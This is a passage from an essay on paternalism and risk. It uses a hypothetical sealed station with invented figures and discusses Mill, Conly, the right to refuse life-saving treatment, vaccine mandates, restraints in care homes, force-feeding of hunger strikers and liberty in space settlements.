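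This works only if the station can run the regimes side by side and the risks fall on the people who choose them. Suppose residents who go outside sometimes meet people from a neighbouring station and bring back an infection. The cautious resident stays in, but her risk of death still rises from 1 to 4 per 10,000 a year, and her score falls from 0 to 2 − 2 × 4 = −6. She gives Supervised a score of −4, so if guides could prevent the infections, she would rather have everyone live under Supervised than choose for herself. She would prefer this at any added risk above 2 per 10,000 a year.

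Infection is a problem because one person's choice endangers another. In other cases, people must share one level of safety even though they don't endanger each other. Residents who breathe the same air cannot each set their own oxygen level. A coastal town cannot build a three-metre sea wall for citizens who accept more risk and a five-metre wall for those who accept less, and an army cannot easily defend one house and leave the house next door undefended. If the town never decides on a wall, everyone still shares one level of protection, so people still cannot follow their own rankings. Gaus's test, which asks whether each person prefers a rule to having none, may rule out some heights for the wall, but several could pass.

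People can sometimes confine a shared risk to those who choose to take it. The station could seal off one wing with its own ventilation, or require anyone who comes back from outside to spend five days in quarantine. But separate ventilation costs money the residents might have spent on something else, and quarantine confines the adventurous residents for the cautious ones' safety. The residents still have to decide together whether to keep their choices separate and who should bear the burden.

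They also need a limit on how much risk one person may impose on another. Almost everything people do puts someone at slight risk. Cooking, for example, can start a fire. If any added risk justified a common rule, individuals would have almost nothing left to decide, but if no risk did, the cautious resident would have no protection from her neighbours' infections. The residents will disagree about the limit for much the same reasons that they disagree about the door, but they may find it easier to settle by voting because the limit is a single number. Each resident probably has a preferred limit and likes others less the further they are from it, so a majority vote would usually choose the median resident's preferred limit.

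## Whether a person may be kept alive against their will

When going outside endangers only the person who goes, the residents don't need a common rule to protect one another. The director might still lock the door for that person's sake. This would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, a rule now known as the harm principle. The adult's own good, he wrote, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". The principle also protects adults who take risks together, as long as they all consent, so two residents who agree to cross a glacier on one rope should be as free to do it as one who crosses alone.

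### Mill's reasons and exceptions

Mill was a utilitarian, so he had to explain how leaving people alone makes their lives go better. He thought that each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances best, and that when society interferes in private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. He also thought that choosing is part of living well. People who plan their own lives have to observe, judge, predict and control themselves, and someone who followed a good path that others had chosen would use few of these abilities. He held that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode".

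In *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that the utilitarian part of this case supports only a presumption against interference. That presumption may be overridden if officials know more than the residents about thin ice. He thinks even the argument from the value of choosing allows some paternalism, because a brief interference now can preserve many years of choosing later, as when someone pulls a distracted walker back from a crevasse.

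Mill himself made exceptions for children and for societies he considered backward, though few of his admirers would defend the second exclusion today. His best-known exception is in *On Liberty*'s chapter on applications. If an officer sees a man stepping onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the officer may seize him and turn him back. Mill says this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the officer may warn an adult in his right mind and must then let him decide. Outings at the station are only risky in this sense, because almost everyone who goes out comes back, even under Open, with 20 deaths per 10,000 people a year.

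Mill would also refuse to enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery. He wanted to leave people alone so that they could be free, and this man would give up all his later freedom in one act. A defender of the life-first rule could say the same about a patient who refuses a treatment she needs to survive, since death would also end her freedom to choose. The comparison is imperfect because the slave goes on living under another person's will, while the patient who dies does not. Refusing to enforce a contract also leaves everyone's body alone, whereas forcing a transfusion on a patient does not. Still, Mill gives some weight to a person's future freedom against her present choice, and he did not explain how far this reasoning extends.

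### Means, ends and knowledge of the risks

Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a version of Mill's bridge in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but would let him cross once he understood the danger. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even then. Some writers use the terms differently. Lichtenberg, for example, contrasts hard paternalism with a soft kind that steers people without forcing them. In this section, "soft" describes the reason for interfering, not how gently it is done.

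Paternalists can also interfere with a person's means or with their ends. If the resident with *k* = 0.5 wants Open only because he underestimates its death rate, a director who makes him take a guide interferes with his means but serves his ends. The resident with *k* = 0.1 knows the death rate and still prefers Open, so making him take a guide interferes with his ends.

A person may know the facts and still choose poor means. For example, a smoker may understand the risks and want a long life, yet keep failing to quit. Taking away his cigarettes is hard paternalism, because he smokes knowingly, but it interferes only with his means. A whiskey ban is harder to classify when someone wants both whiskey and good health. An official who bans whiskey for the sake of health changes how much weight he gives to one of his existing goals against another, which is very close to changing his *k*.

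### Conly's case for bans

The American philosopher Sarah Conly thinks governments should sometimes force people to use better means to reach their own goals. Her book *Against Autonomy* (2013) starts from psychological research showing that people often choose badly, for example because they put too much weight on the present and are too optimistic about their own risks. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, Sunstein concludes that outsiders may know the probabilities better than the people choosing, contrary to what Mill thought. Conly doubts that care and introspection can cure these faults.

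According to *Against autonomy* (2014), a review in Contemporary Political Theory, Sarah Conly defends a "means-only paternalism" that leaves people to set their own goals. Cigarettes are her clearest case. Most smokers try to quit, which suggests that they would be better off without cigarettes by their own standards, and she would ban making and importing them. She has said she would drop her opposition to smoking if smokers turned out to prefer it to their health. She does not propose a general ban on alcohol, because many people seem to value drinking more than the health it costs them.

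In Jacobin's *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), an interview published in October, Conly says that liberties, like toothpaste, are valuable only for what they bring about. Toothpaste is valuable because it protects teeth, and people would throw it out if they found something that worked better. In her view, the liberty to vote is very valuable because it does a great deal of good, but a liberty that does more harm than good has no value, and losing it "is no loss". This last step seems too quick, because a justified ban can still be a loss to people who enjoyed the liberty, just as an operation can be well worth having and still hurt.

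It may seem to follow that doctors should save patients who refuse treatment, since few consequences are worse than death. But Conly's argument for bans does not support this:

1. A government may override someone's choice when this helps her to achieve her own ends.
2. Some people have ends that they rank above survival.
3. When such a person knowingly refuses a life-saving treatment that conflicts with those ends, forcing it on her defeats them.
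4. Therefore, the argument gives no reason to force it on her.

Gerald Dworkin argues the second point in *Against Autonomy*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He objects that many of Conly's examples assume that people give their health "a kind of lexical priority" over their other ends. He lists people who don't, including Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and women who risk death for the chance of giving birth to a healthy child. Hospitals give competent patients an absolute right to decide about their treatment, and Dworkin doubts that someone who judges every liberty by its consequences can justify that right. He does not say that nobody should ever interfere with such decisions.

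Conly could reply that respecting a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of treatment has the best consequences if we measure them by what the Witness values. Her view of liberty would then support the refusal. To reach the opposite result, she would have to measure consequences by length of life, but she denies having any standard for criticising people's ends.

Her newer book, *The Limits of Liberty* (2025), does propose respecting patients' autonomy less than doctors do now, according to Agenda Bookshop's description, which mentions vaccinating people against their will. But this is mostly a different argument. Leiby's 2026 review explains that the book starts from a sense of global emergency, brought on by climate change, pandemics and disinformation. Conly (2025) writes on the Page 99 Test blog that its main claim is that people should not have liberties that do great harm to others, and Mill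 could agree with much of that.

Paternalistic bans also need penalties. When a reckless driver complains about his punishment, the state can answer that he endangered other people. Dworkin finds it much harder to say why a motorcyclist without a helmet deserves condemnation, since imprudence doesn't wrong anybody. Conly would often pursue the supplier instead of the user, but the state would then be jailing a manufacturer for selling adults something they wanted. This objection applies only to punishment, so a government could still tax cigarettes or require cars that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt.

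### Bans, nudges and lessons

In *Coercive Paternalism vs. Libertarian Paternalism vs. Antipaternalism*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) compares Conly's coercive paternalism with two rival positions. Supporters of all three accept that people make mistakes. Coercive paternalists conclude that governments should use more bans and mandates. Libertarian paternalists, including Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, prefer nudges, such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment in a pension plan that people can leave. Antipaternalists would at most teach people to choose better, for example by improving their grasp of statistics.

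Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* sets out the serious objections that supporters of coercion, supporters of nudges and antipaternalists raise against one another. Critics of coercion say that officials may not know what people want and may be serving a powerful lobby. Critics of nudges say that many of them do little or no good, so a government that knows people are ruining their lives and only sends reminders lacks the courage of its convictions. Antipaternalists have to explain what should happen to people who make a disastrous choice before education has worked. They can answer that people have a right to make their own mistakes, but this is less persuasive when someone has misread a label than when they have thought the matter through.

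Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that the case for coercion is stronger when all or most people are making the same mistake. He thinks nudges often do better when people differ, and that antipaternalism makes a good deal of sense when they differ but are well informed and unbiased.

At the station, the effect of banning going out alone depends on the mix of people. If the director imposes the ban, the well-informed resident with *k* = 0.1 loses 1.5, because his score falls from 7 to 5.5 under Supervised. The misinformed resident with *k* = 0.5 gains 4.5, because his score with the true death rate rises from −1 to 3.5. If everyone who wants to go out alone is like one of these two, and we can add their scores, the ban does more good than harm when more than a quarter of them are misinformed. A notice on the door with the correct figures would be better still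 if everyone believed it, because the misinformed would change their minds and the others would lose nothing. If half of those who want to go out alone are misinformed, the notice does more good than the ban as long as it convinces more than two-thirds of that half.

Even when the ban comes out better in this comparison, it doesn't help the resident with *k* = 0.1. He gives up his solitary walks for the sake of neighbours who have misjudged the danger. That may be fair to ask of him, but the director can't tell him it is for his own good.

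### Refusing treatment that would save one's life

Refusing medical treatment is a clearer test of paternalism than a general ban, because the main risk falls on the patient and doctors can find out what each patient wants without making one rule for everybody. Many seriously ill people rate certain conditions as no better than death, so a patient may refuse treatment without being mistaken about the facts.

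In 2002 an English court heard the case of Ms B, a woman paralysed from the neck down who wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. They refused, hoping that she would try rehabilitation first. The judge found that she was competent to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Doctors at another hospital then switched off the ventilator, and she died. A rule that always puts preserving life first would have justified the first hospital in keeping her on the ventilator against her will for as long as it could keep her alive.

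The right to refuse depends on capacity, the ability to make the decision in question. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if a disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- remember it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it;
- communicate her decision.

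Doctors must presume that an adult has capacity, and may not infer that she lacks it merely because her decision is unwise. If a doctor could treat the refusal itself as proof of incapacity, patients would be free only to agree with their doctors. The requirement that a patient be able to "weigh" information is the part of the capacity test most open to abuse, because a doctor who can't imagine putting a religious rule above survival may conclude that the patient is unable to weigh the two, when she has weighed them and reached a different answer.

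Unconscious patients cannot refuse treatment, so some people refuse it in advance. Under the same Act, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. It lapses if the person withdraws it while they still have capacity, or later does something clearly inconsistent with it.

### *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*

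Law and Pluralism's *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* describes the case of Rosa Edelmira Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Spain who needed surgery for a uterine fibroid. In 2017 she registered an advance directive refusing blood transfusions even if her life was in danger, though she would accept any treatment that did not involve blood. The next year she went into hospital with serious internal bleeding and signed another refusal. The hospital sent her to one in Madrid that could treat patients without transfusions.

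The doctors in Madrid expected her to arrive in a very unstable condition, so they faxed a duty judge for instructions. They wrote that she had refused "all types of treatment" and had done so verbally. Both statements misrepresented her wishes. The judge, who did not know who she was, authorised whatever was necessary to save her life. Surgeons operated and gave her blood, and nobody told her beforehand about the judge's decision or the operation. She survived, and the Spanish courts rejected her appeals.

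In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the Court's most important cases, held unanimously that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. It awarded her €12,000. The judges affirmed that a competent adult may refuse treatment even when refusing will be fatal, and that the public interest in keeping a patient alive must yield to the patient's interest in directing their own life.

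The violation the Court found was narrower than these principles and concerned how the decision was reached. The judge lacked essential information about her written refusals, nobody directly addressed whether she could still decide for herself, and no one consulted her relatives. The later appeals did not correct these failures. The Court did not question the doctors' motives or their view that she was in danger.

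The right to refuse also has limits. In an emergency, a refusal has to come from someone with legal capacity who decides freely and understands the consequences. It must be clear, specific and known to the staff, and must reflect what the patient wants now. If doctors have reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, they should make reasonable efforts to find out. If they still can't establish that the patient refuses treatment, they should save the patient's life.

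European states treat advance directives differently, and the Court left each free to decide whether to make them binding and what formalities to require. Spain had chosen to make them binding, so it had to have a system that worked. A Jehovah's Witness who falls unconscious in a country with weaker rules might get less protection than Pindo Mulla was entitled to.

The Court's approach puts the patient's choice first if her refusal is established and her survival first if it is not. Putting survival first in doubtful cases makes sense because death is irreversible. How sure doctors should be before they let someone die depends on how much worse an unwanted death is than an unwanted transfusion. Suppose it is nine times as bad, and let *p* be the probability that the refusal is genuine. Treating the patient then risks a wrong of size 1 with probability *p*, and not treating her risks a wrong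 of size 9 with probability 1 − *p*, so doctors should treat her unless *p* is above 0.9. If the ratio is 99 to 1, they need to be more than 99 percent sure that the refusal is genuine before withholding treatment.

A cautious rule for doubtful cases still requires someone to decide how much weight to give life against freedom, and a devout Jehovah's Witness may think a transfusion is worse than death. The cautious rule is easier to defend than a life-first rule, under which doctors would treat the patient even if they were sure she refused. A patient can protect herself from the cautious rule by making her wishes plain.

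### Children, doubt, pressure and changes of mind

The harm principle never covered children, and courts in Europe decide disputes about a child's treatment mainly by the child's best interests. Even if parents may refuse blood for themselves, refusing it for a small child puts someone else's life at risk. Cases involving teenagers are harder. In the English case *Re E*, a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia refused transfusions. The judge thought him intelligent but doubted that he grasped what dying in that way would be like, and authorised the treatment. When he turned eighteen, he refused again and died. His conviction evidently lasted, but the judge could not have known it would, since many people abandon the beliefs they held at fifteen.

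Mental illness can raise doubts about a person's capacity to decide without removing it. In *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia who believed he was a great doctor refused to have a gangrenous leg amputated, although a surgeon gave him only a 15 percent chance of surviving without the amputation. The judge found that he understood the information, believed it and had weighed it, so he still had the right to refuse despite his delusions. He survived without the operation, but the judge's decision would have been just as sound if he had died.

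Doctors are also tempted to step in when a patient's choice contradicts what he has said he values, because overriding him can seem to respect his real wishes. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient called Lazaroff, who in the surgeon Atul Gawande's opinion "chose badly". The essay argues that people can choose contrary to their values and still exercise autonomy. For example, someone may break a resolution and not regret it. A doctor who notices a contradiction has a good reason to ask the patient about it, but not yet a reason to overrule him.

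Pressure from other people can invalidate a refusal. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman who had been in a car accident refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness. The daughter was not a Witness, and staff had played down the chance that she would need a transfusion. The Court of Appeal held that doctors were right to give her one when her condition became critical. But it would be a mistake to treat every belief learned from family or church as the result of pressure, since hardly anyone's values would then count as their own. Doctors can reasonably ask to speak to the patient alone and check that she knows what will happen if she refuses.

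The European judges observed that a competent patient is as free to change her decision as to keep to it. Sometimes the change is plain. Conly thinks that if a Witness who has opposed transfusions for years asks for one, doctors should give it without settling whether he has lost his nerve or changed his values, because he can reconsider later if he lives. At other times doctors have to infer the change. In a 2003 English case, a young woman who had signed an advance refusal as a Witness later became engaged to a Muslim and promised to return to Islam, her childhood religion. When she fell dangerously ill and couldn't speak for herself, the judge found that her refusal no longer stood.

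Dementia is more troubling, because the patient may have no settled view to consult. Suppose a woman signs a document refusing all life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Ten years later she has dementia, enjoys her music and her lunch, and catches pneumonia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow her earlier wishes because they express how she wanted her life as a whole to go. His critic Rebecca Dresser thought they should attend to the woman's current interests. Mill's remarks on slavery give Dresser some support, because the earlier woman is using her freedom to bind someone who can no longer release herself and who seems glad to be alive.

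### The claim to help in dying

In *Kathleen Stock on the Case Against Assisted Death*, an interview by Yascha Mounk, the British philosopher Kathleen Stock argues that supporters of assisted dying blur the difference between asking to be left alone, as a patient does when she refuses a ventilator, and asking somebody to supply a lethal drug. She says that the liberal right to do what one wants with one's body is a right to non-interference, and that most people who want an assisted death are asking for more than that.

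Mounk replies that in most jurisdictions the state prosecutes a doctor, or even a relative, who helps a dying person carry out a clearly documented wish to die. That is interference, and the harm principle counts against it if the helper is willing and the patient competent. According to Public Discourse, the legal scholar John Keown points out that doctors regularly and rightly refuse some requests, such as one for recreational narcotics, and thinks they have even more reason to refuse a request to be killed. This is a good reason not to require doctors to help, but punishing those who are willing needs a further justification, such as the danger that frail people will feel pressured to ask for death. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that danger as a ground for Britain's ban on assisted suicide in *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), and held that the right to life does not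 include a right to die.

Where assisted dying is legal, the rules differ considerably. Oregon, whose law took effect in 1997, allows doctors to prescribe a lethal drug to competent adults whom they expect to die within six months, and patients must take it themselves. In the Netherlands, under a law in force since 2002, the doctor may administer the drug, and the patient need not be dying. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Neither law requires any doctor to take part. So even in these places, a patient only has permission to accept help from a willing doctor. This is much less than the right of Ms B, whose doctors had to stop treatment whether they wanted to or not.

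### When a refusal endangers other people

The European judges noted that Pindo Mulla's refusal posed no direct risk to anyone else's health. Refusing a vaccine may pose such a risk. Mill thought that society has jurisdiction over conduct that harms the interests of others, and may discuss whether interfering would do more good than harm, but he did not think it always would.

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the United States Supreme Court heard the case of Henning Jacobson, a pastor who was fined five dollars, but not forcibly vaccinated, for refusing a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. He argued that compulsion violated his liberty and said that an earlier vaccination had made him ill. The Court rejected his claim and upheld the state's power to require vaccination, though it suggested that the law should not apply to an adult whose health the vaccine would seriously damage.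 The American Council on Science and Health's *Bioethics of Medical Freedom vs. Public Health* reports a surge in lawsuits over religious objections to COVID-19 vaccination and says that states have increasingly given way to vaccine resistance in recent legislation.

Suppose a vaccine would prevent five deaths among people who don't want it and one death among their neighbours. All six deaths count in favour of compulsion under a life-first rule, but only the neighbour's death counts under the harm principle, so a government applying that principle must ask whether saving one life justifies forcing everyone to be vaccinated. Two officials who accept the same figures could therefore disagree about the mandate.

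The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set off a dispute of this sort in April 2026 when he announced that military personnel would no longer have to get the flu vaccine. Public health experts replied that the vaccine is safe and effective, and that the change would cause more serious illness and leave the forces less ready to fight. In Undark's *When Scientific Arguments Obscure Moral Ones, Democracy Suffers*, the political scientist Gwen Ottinger argues that this reply missed the point, because Hegseth had ranked bodily autonomy and religious liberty above preventing illness. He had not attacked vaccines, which remain available to anyone who wants one. His critics, she argues, ranked these values the other way round without admitting that they were ranking anything. Ottinger adds that Hegseth blurred the issue by calling the old requirement "not rational", as if its scientific basis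 were at fault.

She is right that no vaccine trial can show how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent a case of flu. But the facts matter more here than her account suggests, because they determine which moral question the Pentagon faces. If vaccinating one sailor does little to protect the others on the ship, the requirement mainly serves to keep that sailor healthy, for his own sake or the navy's. If it protects them a great deal, his refusal puts people who sleep a metre away from him at risk without their agreement. Ottinger says that someone might prefer the risk of falling ill, and of infecting people he loves, to an unwanted medical procedure. He is entitled to risk his own health, but the people he loves may want a say in whether he risks theirs.

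## Care homes, prisons and sealed habitats where safety rules are hard to escape

A sailor who objects to a medical rule cannot leave until the ship reaches port, and the officers who enforce the rule also control his food, water and bunk. Most people can more easily avoid a safety rule they dislike. A climber can join another club, and a patient can usually find another doctor. In a controlled environment, one authority controls the conditions of survival, and leaving is impossible or difficult. Prisons and the sealed station fit this description well. Care homes fit it less well because residents may be free to move out, though a frail person with nowhere else to live can seldom do so.

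The director of a sealed station can enforce rules without guards because residents depend on her to stay alive. She can turn down a resident's heating or give someone else the better suit. Residents may also hesitate to complain about her for the same reason.

People in such places often share risks, because a fire or an infection in one room can soon spread to the next. The authority also tends to count deaths but not lost freedom. Officials certify a death and often hold an inquiry, but they file no report when a resident has not been outdoors for months.

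### How rules tighten when only deaths count

Suppose the company that owns the station judges its director only by the number of deaths. She starts under Open and adds five measures over several years, each of which saves some lives. The figures are again invented. The last column gives the score of the resident with *k* = 0.5, who subtracts half a point for each death.

| Strictest measure so far | Freedom | Deaths per 10,000 people a year | Score |
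|---|---|---|---|
| None (Open) | 9 | 20 | −1 |
| Register of everyone outside | 8.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Guide after dark | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Guide and permit at all times (Supervised) | 6 | 5 | 3.5 |
| One outing a week | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Essential work only (Confined) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The register and the guide after dark suit this resident. He gives up 1.5 points of freedom, and deaths fall from 20 to 6. After that, every new measure makes him worse off, because the director began with the measures that took away the least freedom for each life saved. The register takes away 0.05 points of freedom for each death it prevents, while each of the last three measures takes away a point or more. Even a director who is neither cruel nor fond of power has no reason to stop at the guide after dark, since a report that lists only deaths will show an improvement every time.

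She could also go further than the locked door. Residents would still die doing essential work or falling off ladders, so she could restrict that work and the use of ladders. New restrictions would stop being useful only when they began to cause deaths themselves, for example through suicide or lack of exercise, and she would know to stop only if she noticed the connection.

Chance makes this drift harder to see. A station of a hundred people under Open has one death every five years on average, so about 82 percent of years pass without one. If the director adds a useless rule after a fatal accident, the next year will probably be free of deaths anyway, and the rule will seem to have worked. Repealing it later is risky for her because people will blame her if someone dies the following month, whereas nobody can point to a victim if she keeps it.

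The company could slow the drift by asking how many days residents spent indoors against their wishes, or by letting each rule lapse after a year unless the residents renew it. Either reform would at least make the director defend the last three measures, though neither would settle how much freedom residents should give up to save a life.

### Residents who come to prefer confinement

She might answer that nobody complains any more. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what people can get, like those of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, in *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, the astrobiologist Cockell (2009) thinks that confined people's ideas of liberty would naturally narrow in space settlements.

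A resident's *k* might rise from 0.5 to 2 during years of confinement, so that he truthfully says he prefers Confined. If his answer were enough to justify confining him, almost any rule could become justified if it lasted long enough.

But he may have grown tired of the cold as he got older. The director could learn more by opening the door for a summer. If he tries going out and still prefers to stay in, there is more reason to respect his preference. Even then she couldn't be certain, because so long indoors may have left him unfit or afraid. The preferences of people who had grown up indoors would be even harder to judge, because they would have nothing to compare indoor life with.

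### Care homes and the dignity of risk

Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, argued that institutions can harm people by keeping them too safe. His title uses the standard term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities. He ran an association for children with these disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, and had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm he found youth clubs whose disabled members had to learn to reach the city centre on their own. Club leaders sometimes took them on an outing and then arranged to be "called away". In a Swedish workshop, deaf men with intellectual disabilities worked at heavy lathes. They could not hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman taught them to watch for signs of it.

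Perske thought that American institutions had done the opposite, removing risk a little at a time from people's jobs, friendships and buildings. When a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, some local governments required an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring. A staff member could move his own family of the same size into the same house without any of these. Each requirement probably seemed sensible to the official who added it. Perske concluded that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

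He wanted disabled people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, suited to their abilities, rather than face every danger. His usual standard was the risk that other people already took in the same job or the same kind of house. This standard is useful because nobody has to decide how much risk to life a given freedom justifies. If a factory lets other workers use a punch press, it needs a reason to forbid a disabled worker who can use it as safely. But the standard gives no guidance on a station where everybody lives under the same rule, because nobody there has more freedom to serve as a comparison.

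The idea outlasted the institutions Perske was criticising. In *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours, a disability rights leader, and Gaventa treat it as a foundation of the movement for disabled people's self-determination. They warn that relatives and policymakers can be so anxious to protect people that they take away chances to learn from mistakes. Perske's evidence was weak, however, because he reported what he saw on a tour and did not count accidents. He conjectured that the workers stayed safe partly because their foremen expected them to, but the foremen may also have chosen the most careful workers for the dangerous machines.

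### Testing whether restraint keeps people safe

Nursing homes offer better evidence. Staff in many homes use bed rails, belts and fixed tables to stop frail residents from getting up and falling. German law protects residents' freedom of movement, but restraint was still common there in 2012, when Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues published *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints*. They ran a randomised trial to test whether training staff would reduce restraint, and they also recorded falls.

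The researchers recruited 36 nursing homes in and around Hamburg and Witten, counting a few self-contained units within a larger home. Each had reported restraining at least a fifth of its residents. They randomly assigned 18 homes to the training and 18 to a comparison group. They randomised whole homes because training changes how nurses treat everyone in the building. The trial covered 4,449 residents. Nearly two-thirds of those living there at the start had some cognitive impairment.

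In the training group, nurses attended a 90-minute session, a few nurses in each home had extra training, and managers publicly backed the programme. Relatives and legal guardians also received information. The main message was that staff could do without restraints, and the researchers did not offer a list of substitute devices. The comparison homes got brochures and a short presentation. Six months later, observers who did not know which homes had received the training visited each home three times in one day.

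| | Training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in restraints at the start | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Residents in restraints after six months | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Residents who fell during the study | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Residents with a fracture from a fall | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Residents on psychotropic drugs after six months | 54.7% | 54.0% |

After six months, the 6.5 percentage point gap in restraint between the groups was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 12.4). The groups did not differ significantly in falls, fractures or drugs, so there is no sign that nurses replaced belts with sedatives. The whole programme cost about €27,000, or roughly €1,500 per home.

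The trial does not prove that removing restraints is harmless. The confidence interval for falls runs from 9.4 percentage points fewer in the training group to 3.5 points more. The training also changed the treatment of only about one resident in fifteen. If freeing those residents had raised their chance of falling by 20 percentage points, a serious harm to them, the overall rate would have risen by only about 1.3 points, which the trial could easily have missed. Six months is also a short period, and head nurses knew the dates of the visits, although they had agreed not to tell their staff.

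Later research supports this. Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints*, a 2023 review of 11 studies with 19,003 participants, found that programmes to change a home's policy and culture probably reduce the share of residents who are restrained by about 14 percent, and the share restrained with belts by nearly half. These programmes may make little or no difference to falls, but the reviewers had low certainty in that evidence. They could not tell whether staff training alone reduces the use of restraint. Another review, *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs*, also found no statistically significant rise in falls or injuries.

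Cochrane explains that a resident strapped into a chair all day walks less and may become more likely to fall when she gets up. Restraints can also injure people directly and contribute to pressure ulcers and incontinence. An earlier study by Meyer and Köpke found that German care homes varied widely in their use of restraints, which suggested that ordinary care was possible without them.

Safety and freedom therefore seem to have conflicted less in these homes than nurses had assumed. Staff could remove some restraints without a detectable rise in falls, so even someone who put safety first had little reason to keep them. The evidence is weaker on how many more restraints homes could safely remove. A belt might still protect a particular resident who tries to stand every few minutes and cannot. The trial also did not ask residents how much risk they would accept to move freely, so it cannot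 show what a home should do when safety and freedom do conflict.

### Prisoners who refuse food

Better care cannot remove the conflict so easily when a prisoner goes on hunger strike. If he keeps refusing food, he will die unless the authorities meet his demands or force-feed him, usually by holding him down and passing a tube through his nose into his stomach.

The 2017 revision of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), an international guide for doctors, describes forced feeding of a mentally competent striker as "never ethically acceptable". The association regards feeding by force or under restraint as inhuman and degrading, even when the doctor means well. It holds that helping patients includes respecting their wishes and does not require prolonging life in every circumstance. Doctors who work in prisons owe their first loyalty to the patient,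 not to the prison. Strikers rarely want to die, and a doctor they trust may help to find a solution that could not be reached by restraining them.

The ban applies only to refusals that are informed and voluntary. A doctor should speak to the striker in private, because other prisoners, relatives or officials may be putting pressure on him. In exceptional cases, she may resuscitate a striker who has lost capacity if she thinks he signed his refusal under duress. If he then regains capacity and still refuses food, she should respect his decision. The World Medical Association's original *Declaration on Hunger Strikers* (1991) gave more prominence to the case for saving life. It opened with a conflict between values and listed the sanctity of life first.

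Judges have been more willing than doctors to allow force-feeding. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) contrasts the doctors' ban with the European Court of Human Rights' view that force-feeding a striker to save his life is compatible with the state's duty to protect him. In *Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* (2005), the Court accepted that force-feeding can be lawful if it is medically necessary, the authorities follow proper procedures and the staff do not use excessively harsh methods. But it found that Ukraine had tortured the prisoner. The authorities had not shown that he needed the food to survive, and staff had used handcuffs, a mouth-widener and a rubber tube.

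The argument for force-feeding prisoners on hunger strike is that when a state locks a man up, it takes over his care, so it has a stronger duty to keep him alive than it has towards people outside. This duty also protects prisoners from their jailers. A government might be glad to be rid of a troublesome protester, and officials who had neglected a prisoner could claim that he had been starving himself. Some American courts have added that hunger strikes threaten order in prisons.

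These are good reasons to offer food and medical care, and to have an independent doctor check that the refusal is genuine. They do not clearly justify force once the doctor has confirmed this. In *Pindo Mulla*, the same European court later affirmed that a competent patient's choice prevails over the public interest in keeping her alive. Custody is the main difference between the two kinds of case. It increases the state's duty of care, but it also gives the state a motive to end the protest, so its claim to be acting for the prisoner's good deserves less trust. In England, a judge held in *Robb* (1995) that a prison could lawfully respect a competent prisoner's refusal of food. The doctors seem to have the better argument where the striker is competent and free from pressure, though both are hard to establish in a prison.

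Force-feeding can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In a letter to the World Medical Association, Physicians for Human Rights (2014) described hunger strikers who developed Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, a form of brain damage, after doctors force-fed them without giving them thiamine, a vitamin they needed. A competent doctor would have given them the vitamin, so this is a stronger argument against careless force-feeding than against force-feeding itself.

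### Who controls the air

Unlike prisoners on Earth, settlers on the Moon or Mars would depend on machines to breathe. In *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty*, Cockell (2008) argues that this would threaten their freedom. The lethal surroundings would force them to accept more safety rules than people have needed anywhere on Earth, including the polar regions. Their dependence on one another would give those in charge many ways to control them, and the usual protections against tyranny would be weak or missing. He warns that the open expanses of space could nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive". His *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that great distances would encourage settlements to become isolated and self-sufficient. A persecuted settler might then have nowhere to go, and her neighbours might never hear from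 anyone who lived differently.

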